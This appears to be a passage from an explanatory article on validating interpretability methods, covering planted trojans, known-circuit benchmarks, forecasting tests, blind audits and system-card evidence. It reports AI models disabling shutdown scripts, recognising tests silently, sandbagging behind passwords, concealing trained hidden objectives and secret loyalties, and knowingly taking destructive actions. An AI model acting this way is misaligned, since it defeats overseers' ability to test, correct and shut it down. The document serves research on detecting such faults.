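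In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues ran a related test with trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a network give a wrong answer. They compared 16 attribution methods with a mask of the trigger's exact position. Most usually came closer to the mask than an edge detector did, but only one, the sliding grey square from Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 paper, consistently beat a blank map. A blank map is harder to beat than it sounds, because a method's map loses points for every faint score outside the trigger, even if a person would spot the trigger at once.

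### Building a model with a known circuit

A planted cue determines which inputs matter. But to test claims about a model's internal parts, researchers need a model with a known *circuit*, which is the set of components that together produce a behaviour.

Researchers can write a short program, for example to sort a list, and translate it directly into the weights of a transformer using Tracr, a tool available since 2023. These weights look very different from those of a trained network, so InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, instead uses small transformers trained to follow a chosen circuit. In both cases, researchers can count how many of the real components a method finds and how many false ones it adds.

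The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, published in 2025, tests methods on a model whose circuit is known and on several ordinary language models. Nobody knows the complete circuits of the ordinary models, so for those the benchmark measures faithfulness, meaning how well the components a method selects reproduce the model's behaviour. The most successful methods for finding circuits either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or learned which connections to switch off. For finding where a model stores a particular variable, a method trained on labelled examples did best, and SAE features were no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

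Known answers can also expose a flaw in the reasoning behind an experiment. In 2017, the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied their field's methods to a simulated microprocessor that ran old video games. They disabled one transistor at a time and found some whose loss stopped *Donkey Kong* but not the other games. These transistors did simple jobs, such as adding binary digits, which that game happened to need. A researcher who found the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that the cells were specific to *Donkey Kong*, even though the intervention was sound and its result was real.

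### Whether success on planted answers carries over

Failure on a planted answer is fairly strong evidence against a method. If an attribution method misses a watermark that is the only cue a model can use, there is little reason to trust the method on a model that can use many cues. Success is harder to interpret, because researchers plant cues simple enough for them to understand, and natural models may rely on more complex ones.

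The published results suggest that methods score lower as the tests become more realistic. SHAP did worse with fainter watermarks. TRAK usually found the source of an invented fact when a single document taught it, but it found few of the sources when many documents taught the same fact, as is probably usual in real training data.

A planted cue can also be harder to find because it is unnatural. Networks may process a brightness change across a whole picture differently from the cues they learn in ordinary use, so a method that misses it might still find an ordinary shortcut. For example, a heatmap revealed the horse classifier's reliance on a copyright mark, which nobody had planted.

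Researchers could measure this directly by making the cue fainter, adding a second cue that carries the same information, or using a larger model, and plotting the score at each level of difficulty. A method whose score falls slowly deserves more trust beyond the tested range than one that is perfect on the easiest version and drops sharply on the next. Zhou and colleagues recommend a more modest "dry run", in which developers plant a cue in a model like the one they plan to examine and check that their method finds it. This would at least reveal whether the method fails on that kind of model. Integrated gradients, for example, apparently didn't work on SwinT.

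### Forecasting new behaviour

Researchers can run prediction tests on the natural model itself, so they don't have to carry results over from another model. A person or program receives the explanation and forecasts what the model will do on new inputs. Researchers then check the forecasts against what the model does.

The film-review model from earlier is right 80% of the time. Suppose that, according to one explanation, it treats "handsome" and "lavish" as praise even in a hostile sentence. Researchers choose 200 new reviews, of which the model labels 160 correctly and 40 incorrectly. Three groups of people see the same 20 examples of the model's past answers. One group also gets the explanation, another gets a false explanation of the same length that names other words, and the third gets only the examples. Everyone predicts the label the *model* will give each new review, even if they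 think that label is wrong. The results below are invented.

| Forecaster | Model right (160) | Model wrong (40) | All (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always assumes the model is right | 160 | 0 | 80% |
| Examples only | 148 | 10 | 79% |
| Examples and false explanation | 144 | 10 | 77% |
| Examples and real explanation | 146 | 24 | 85% |

Over all the reviews, the real explanation raises the score by 6 points over examples alone. The standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so it could easily be luck. But on the model's mistakes, accuracy rises by 35 points, from 25% to 60%, with a standard error of about 10 points. The overall gain is much smaller because anyone who can read a review will usually predict an accurate model's output correctly. The first row shows how well a forecaster can do without understanding anything about the model.

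The explanation must not reveal the answers. If forecasters saw a heatmap for each of the 200 reviews, they could tell that the model had said "positive" when a heatmap was covered in strongly positive scores. Researchers can avoid this by showing explanations only for earlier reviews, or by giving a general rule, as here.

In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran experiments of this kind on five explanation methods, using text and tabular data. Few clearly improved people's forecasts. LIME helped with tabular data, and a method that showed similar examples helped people predict how the model would respond to altered inputs. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

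A program can do the forecasting. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 then used each description to forecast how active the neuron would be on each word of other passages, and the score measured how closely the forecasts followed the real activity. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more.

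Even the good descriptions were less reliable than their scores suggested. Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues tested whether a neuron was active on all mentions of the concept in its description and on nothing else, and whether changing the neuron altered the model's use of that concept. The descriptions with the highest scores still had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or no effect on the model's use of the concepts. SAE features have shown both problems too. Stray words activated supposed "reasoning features", and features that predicted an output did not always control it.

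The film-review example has the same limit. A forecaster would do equally well with the rule "reviews containing 'handsome' tend to get a positive label", which describes the model's behaviour but not its mechanism. To support a claim about the mechanism, the explanation has to predict the result of an intervention, such as what happens to the label when researchers remove the component that supposedly detects "handsome".

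### Three scientific standards

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper from May 2026, combines several of these ideas into a demand that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some experiment could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on slightly different inputs. It is predictive if it forecasts behaviour under conditions that nobody has tried. The paper rates four families of methods:

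| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None meets all three standards. SAEs fall short because the features they find depend on the data used to train them. The paper cites a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers had found in chat conversations and that no longer worked on ordinary web text. The features also depend on the random starting point of training. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two versions of a large SAE, trained on the same data from different starting points, shared only about 30% of their features.

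The ratings are judgements, and the paper gives no rule for assigning them. The "no" for whether attention weights are falsifiable is particularly doubtful. The claim that attention marks the words a model relies on implied a clear prediction about the beer reviews, and the experiment refuted it, so the claim was evidently falsifiable. Whether a claim is falsifiable depends at least as much on how researchers state it as on the method they used. The low rating for reproducibility has better support. In another version of the beer-review experiment, 11 models reached nearly the same accuracy, but the share of attention on the informative words averaged 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

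The reproducibility of a network's explanations also depends on the method used to produce them. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to diagnose chest X-rays and measured how much each network's heatmaps changed during the last phase of training. They used only X-rays that every network had diagnosed correctly both before and after that phase. A score of 1 means that the highlighted areas did not move. InceptionV3 scored 0.777 and DenseNet201 scored 0.699 with one heatmap method, but they scored 0.643 and 0.690 with another. A developer could therefore make either network look more dependable by choosing the method. Stability alone also doesn't make a method good, since guided backpropagation's maps remained stable even when the network was destroyed.

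Prediction is the most useful of the three standards because researchers can use it to choose between explanations that meet the other two. But this works only if they commit to their predictions beforehand. The position paper gives the example of a model whose internal directions for gender and profession overlap. Someone who reports the overlap can "explain" almost any later mistake about female doctors. A real forecast would specify the measure of overlap, the value at which mistakes should start, and the sentences the model should get wrong. Somebody else could then test the model on those sentences.

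## Testing a method on safety tasks

A researcher can correctly predict a result in advance and still learn nothing useful. Testing a method on a downstream task only partly guards against this, because the task can be useful but unrelated to safety. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed keeping task-based validation but choosing tasks that serve as proxies for safety goals.

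### DeepMind's pragmatic vision

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the team, traced the change to its work on SAEs. For the first half of 2024, the team mostly tried to make SAEs reproduce a model's activations more accurately. The scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be, or what an accurate enough one could be used for. The team learned more once it tested SAEs on tasks. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for, such as harmful requests.

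Another reason was that completely reverse-engineering a model, long the field's most ambitious aim, still seemed remote. Models had also begun to do things that safety researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising when they were being tested, so researchers could now study these things directly.

The team is ultimately concerned with future models, which it can't study yet, so it uses *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a goal that can't yet be measured. If the goal is to catch a future model that schemes against its developers, a proxy task might be to find an aim that colleagues have hidden in a current model. A proxy is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal. Making SAEs more accurate failed this test. The team also accepts making a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, so a proxy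 task can be about understanding.

DeepMind's team lets researchers explore freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, before they have to show that their findings help with some task. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which DeepMind's researchers admire, relies on tasks less. It explores until it thinks it understands a behaviour, and uses a task mainly as a final check.

The team also tries simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut it down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that what looked like self-preservation was confusion, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so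 they didn't need to look at its activations. Other researchers found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so confusion may not explain every case. Reading a model's reasoning is much less useful when the model might be hiding something, which is the case that worries safety researchers most.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

DeepMind's favourite example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic put it in scenarios where it could misbehave, and it never did. But it had also become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team built a steering vector from prompts describing a test and prompts describing real use, then subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes the effect both in scenarios designed to tempt the model and in longer audits.

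This is a good result on a safety task because a simple use of activations partly repaired an important test that had stopped working. SAEs did no better than the simple vector, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

The 8% is harder to interpret. It comes from a steered model, not the one Anthropic released, and the vector may have encouraged misconduct as well as removing suspicion. DeepMind's researchers doubt that it did but think this needs checking. They or others could apply the same vector in scenarios the model already takes to be real. If misconduct rises there too, the vector must be doing something besides removing suspicion.

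The example is also more a success for control than for understanding, and DeepMind's team classifies it as using model internals, not as interpretability.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, also called an auditing game, one group trains a fault into a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. This tests understanding more directly than steering does, and the organisers know what the fault is.

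Anthropic ran the best-known audit of this kind in its 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models have 52 strange biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit all but five of these biases. It exploited those five as well, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it to conceal this aim.

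Four teams had up to three days to investigate, and three of them found the aim. They used SAEs, searches of the training data and various ways of questioning the model. The fourth team could only question the model. It lacked access to both the model's internals and the training data, which contained the invented documents, so its failure doesn't show that access to internals made the difference. DeepMind's researchers point out that some of the successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for suspicious documents.

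All four teams were investigating a model that had a hidden aim, so the study couldn't show how often they would have accused an innocent one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one can. One group, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were innocent but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. To win, the investigators had to be at least 90% confident that each guilty model was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each innocent one was, with evidence that a referee found clear.

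After 160 person-hours, they had accused all three innocent models and missed one of the two guilty ones, so they were right about one of the five models. If they had declared every model innocent, they would have been right about three. After a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they were right about two.

Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests, and did better than reading transcripts. But the distracting habits also caused false positives on models that weren't sandbagging. The most effective technique was training each model on a single correct answer, which restored the full performance of both sandbagging models without any interpretability. It sometimes improved the other models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Five models are too few to estimate error rates, but including some that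 weren't sandbagging meant that investigators couldn't get a perfect score by flagging every model.

### Whether access to internals helped

Audits by people are slow, and investigators can't repeat one once they know the answer, so researchers have automated them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses each time and succeeded if any of them was right.

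| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and many forced openings | 51.6% |
| Conversation and many imitated user messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation and many raw text completions | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts, none of which requires access to activations. Some forced the target to begin its answer with particular words, some made it write the user's next message, and some made it continue a text outside any conversation.

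Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. When the researchers had planted the behaviour with invented documents and used the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When they had planted it with example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

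The auditor found a model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone, 8 with SAE features, and 15 with forced openings. The improvement from 1 to 8 would look impressive in a paper about SAEs that didn't also test forced openings.

A tool that raises an auditor's success rate may only have led the auditor to ask better questions, without revealing anything that questioning alone could not. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues designed *Pando* to control for this by giving every auditor the same ten examples of a model's decisions and asking it to predict others. They trained 720 small models, each with a hidden rule for a choice such as whether to buy a car. Each rule used between one and four of the ten facts in the prompt. Some models learned to explain their rule honestly, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. The table shows the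 auditors' accuracy.

| Extra information for the auditor | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refinement of gradients | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Search for matching rules, without internals | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

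When models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked best. When they didn't, relevance patching improved performance by about 4 points over the ten examples alone, and SAE features gave no improvement. Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave to the facts in the prompt. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained an additional 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 0.1% for the SAE tool.

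The last row of the table makes the 4 points look less impressive. When explanations were false, a simple program that searched for rules consistent with the ten examples came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. The program knew what form the rules took, which no real auditor would know. But its result shows that the ten examples contained more information than the language model extracted, so part of the gain from internals may come from making up for the model's weak reasoning about the examples.

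Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help the best possible auditor. Let D be the examples, V the model's own explanation, X a new case, Y the model's decision on it and W the tool's output. Then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The mutual information I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has everything else. If W reveals 0.005 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain is at most √0.0025, or 5 points. If W only repeats what questioning has already revealed, the gain is zero. A real auditor may gain more than this, as people do from explanations, because a tool can also make existing information easier to use.

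### Planted faults and natural behaviour

A planted fault may be much easier to find than one that arises by itself. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that nearly all the models showed it about equally often.

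The models still differed greatly in how easy they were to audit. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly on it, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating those models' answers. Mixing the quirk into a model's original training also tended to hide it well. The ranking of training methods by audit difficulty changed between quirks, so no single method gives a standard level of difficulty.

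How much a tool helps also depends on the type of fault. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three interpretability tools helped an auditor find planted racial biases in medical models, but steering made the auditor worse at finding age biases.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, stopped planting faults. They looked for odd behaviour in models' answers to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function that generates random numbers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

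These experiments became test questions in which an auditor saw the original conversation and judged whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing it if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. Activation oracles, SAEs and a tool that describes activations in plain language had all helped in audits of planted faults, but none of them improved on reading the conversation here. The result held for three families of auditor, and an overnight attempt to find better prompts and settings didn't change it.

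Karvonen and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. A planted fault often appears in the activations as a concept that doesn't belong there, such as a secret word nobody has mentioned. In natural cases, the cause is usually already in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know whether it produced the behaviour. The activation descriptions included that causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

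Their test excluded steering and other interventions on internals, because these would come close to running the experiment that the auditor was supposed to predict. All the behaviours also had causes that a change to the prompt could reveal, whereas auditors most need interpretability when no such change exists. Planted faults aren't always easier to catch than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that models trained directly to sandbag don't reason about it in writing, so investigators can't catch them by reading their reasoning. If a method fails on simple planted faults, there is still little reason to trust it on harder ones. But a method that succeeds on planted faults also needs to be tested on natural behaviour before anyone relies on it.

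### Interpretability evidence in system cards

Developers already use these tools to assess new models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a published report on the model's abilities and risks, states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The card's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them. The card also reports that the model often recognises tests without saying so.

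According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of third-party notes on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview card, activations suggested that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. A companion page, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes one of the tools, an earlier version of the model that Anthropic trained to describe activations in words. The tool may invent things, so Anthropic gave more weight to concepts that appeared in its descriptions at many positions in a text. This is a sensible precaution against random errors, but it would not catch mistakes the tool makes consistently.

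The finding about transgression matters for safety because a model that breaks a rule by accident needs a different remedy from one that breaks it knowingly. But the finding is easy to overinterpret, since a transgression feature might respond to any text about forbidden actions, regardless of who commits them or what the model thinks of them. Researchers could test this by having the model take the same action with and without permission. If the feature is equally active both times, it probably tracks the topic rather than the model's judgement.

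Outside reviewers have said little about this evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought it generally represented its evidence clearly, but that judgement covers the whole report and has little bearing on interpretability. A reader of Anthropic's earlier pilot report on sabotage risk remarked that it used no interpretability. By August 2026, Anthropic's definition of misalignment mentioned interpretability. As thezvi quotes it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a computation is misaligned if a reasonable person would object to it after fully understanding it, "e.g. via powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". The blogger likes the definition, but developers can't yet apply it directly.

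The most detailed criticism comes from Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic. They observe that system cards use interpretability on questions with no known answer, mostly with caveats about how far to trust the results. They also looked at four published cases in which the tool for describing activations had helped to explain a model's odd behaviour. In one, a model answered English prompts in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In every case, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A guess still has to be checked, and the tool might help researchers choose among several, though it didn't help when Karvonen and colleagues tested something close to this on natural behaviour.

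### Objections to proxy tasks

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. DeepMind's team accepts that this applies to proxy tasks. For example, a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by learning to catch only models that write "I should lie now", but miss models that lie more carefully. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for ways their own tasks could mislead them. A reviewer who supports the pragmatic approach thought this was good advice but not a solution, because it doesn't tell researchers how to recognise when a proxy no longer tracks its goal.

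AuditBench supports the reviewer's point. Running a full audit for every design decision was impractical, so AuditBench tuned its tools by testing whether their output contained useful hints. Some tools that did well on such tests didn't help the auditor find the fault. The auditor ignored them, followed false leads or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence.

Researchers can detect some of this drift by reserving a second task that nobody tunes against. Suppose a tool improves from 60% to 75% on the first task and from 55% to 68% on the reserved one. If further tuning raises the first score to 90% but leaves the second at 68%, the later improvement is probably specific to the first task. This check works only while the second task stays reserved, and both tasks could still be poor guides to future models.

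Another critic thinks the pragmatic approach is a trap because understanding models and improving a safety score are competing aims. Interpretability researchers have the extra work of studying internals, but reviewers compare their results with those of prompting and retraining. The work that survives is therefore whatever beats those methods, whether or not it improves understanding. The critic recommends committing to one aim, and thinks tools that describe activations in words fail at both because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may include reasoning that never took place.

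The danger is real, but the conclusion seems too strong. Blind audits and predictions about interventions both test understanding, so a team can adopt the pragmatic approach without judging all its work by safety scores. But it should not treat a better safety score as evidence of understanding, or understanding as evidence that a method will improve safety scores. The vector that made Sonnet 4.5 less suspicious can be valuable without explaining how the model recognises tests, and a correct explanation would be worth publishing even if a prompt worked better than the vector. A tool that gives descriptions in words can suggest hypotheses even if it sometimes invents things, provided that somebody tests those hypotheses by other means.

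In the longest discussion under DeepMind's announcement, one commenter argued that important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world even after inventing it, let alone before. The commenter feared that a generation of safety researchers had settled for small improvements and would forget that a fundamental understanding of intelligence was possible. Someone replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that many people sincerely believe these can reduce the risks substantially. Another commenter noted that curiosity also produced much of the AI progress that now worries people.

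DeepMind's team thinks basic science may well produce the largest successes and wants some of the field to pursue it, though its members disagree about how much. But the team believes that curiosity-driven work already attracts more researchers than its value justifies, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical. This conclusion depends on how many people do each kind of work, which the team admits is hard to tell. The two-week limit is the most questionable part of the proposal. Two weeks is reasonable for checking whether a vector changes a model's behaviour, but the limit could easily lead researchers to abandon a project that needs a year to produce its first useful result. The team makes an exception for inherently slow work, such as developing a new architecture.

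### Designing one safety test

The film-review model that a saboteur rigged to praise one studio is a simple example. The safety goal is to find hidden loyalties in AI assistants. All the numbers below are invented.

The claim is that, with the same time and budget, an auditor who can read a model's SAE features names the favoured studio more often than one who can only question the model, and doesn't accuse more innocent models. This claim is about usefulness and doesn't imply that every feature has the right label.

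The researchers plant a fault in 200 small models by training each to favour a particular studio, which varies between models. They use five training methods, including training on invented documents and imitation of another biased model, on 40 models each. They adjust the training until all the models favour their studios about equally strongly, and check that none reveals this preference when asked. They also use the same methods to train 200 control models to have a harmless habit, such as mentioning the weather. Without these controls, a tool could succeed just by detecting that a model had recently been trained on something unusual.

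The researchers develop their tool on a separate batch of models with different studios, made with only three of the five methods. They then fix every setting before anybody audits the 400 held-out test models. The auditor doesn't know which models are guilty, and must name one studio or answer "none". With ten guesses, the auditor could make wrong accusations without penalty.

The test compares three auditors, two of which are baselines. The first only questions the model, using the best automatic prompts available. The second also reads false SAE features, taken from a different model in the test, as a control. The third gets the real features instead. All three have the same total budget, including the time they spend reading features.

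| Auditor | Guilty models solved (of 200) | Innocent models accused (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 90 | 6 |
| Questions and false features | 86 | 10 |
| Questions and real features | 120 | 8 |

The real features raise the success rate from 45% to 60%. Every auditor examined the same models, so the uncertainty depends on the models where their results differ. Suppose the auditor with real features solved *b* = 50 models that questioning missed, and questioning solved *c* = 20 that the other auditor missed. With *n* = 200, the standard error of the gain is

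√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(70 − 4.5) / 200 ≈ 4 percentage points

The 95% interval for the gain therefore runs from about 7 to 23 points. Auditing each model 16 times would make the result for that model more precise, but the sample size would still be 200 models, not 3,200.

The auditor with real features wrongly flagged 8 of the 200 models that had no hidden loyalty, a false-alarm rate of 4%. If hidden loyalties are rare, most of its alarms could still be false. For example, if one model in 100 has a hidden loyalty, then among 10,000 models the auditor would correctly flag 60 of the 100 that have one and wrongly flag 396 of the others, so only 13% of its alarms would be right. An alarm would therefore justify further investigation, but would not be enough to justify withdrawing a product.

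The researchers write down what counts as failure before the test. They might decide that a gain of less than 10 points isn't worth the extra work. The method then fails if the whole 95% interval lies below 10 points, if real features don't clearly beat false ones, or if the auditor accuses more than 5% of innocent models. For example, if *b* were 24 and *c* were 20, the gain would be 2 points, with an interval from about −4 to 9, so the method would fail. An interval from −2 to 14 would be inconclusive, and the researchers would need more models.

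The researchers should also report the results for each training method. Suppose questioning solves 18 of the 40 models in every group. The auditor with real features solves 36 of those trained on invented documents, but only 14 of those that learned by imitation. The overall gain would still be 15 points, but the tool would have made the auditor slightly worse on one kind of model. The researchers could then recommend the tool only for models similar to those it helped with, and they would still have to test it on faults that nobody planted.
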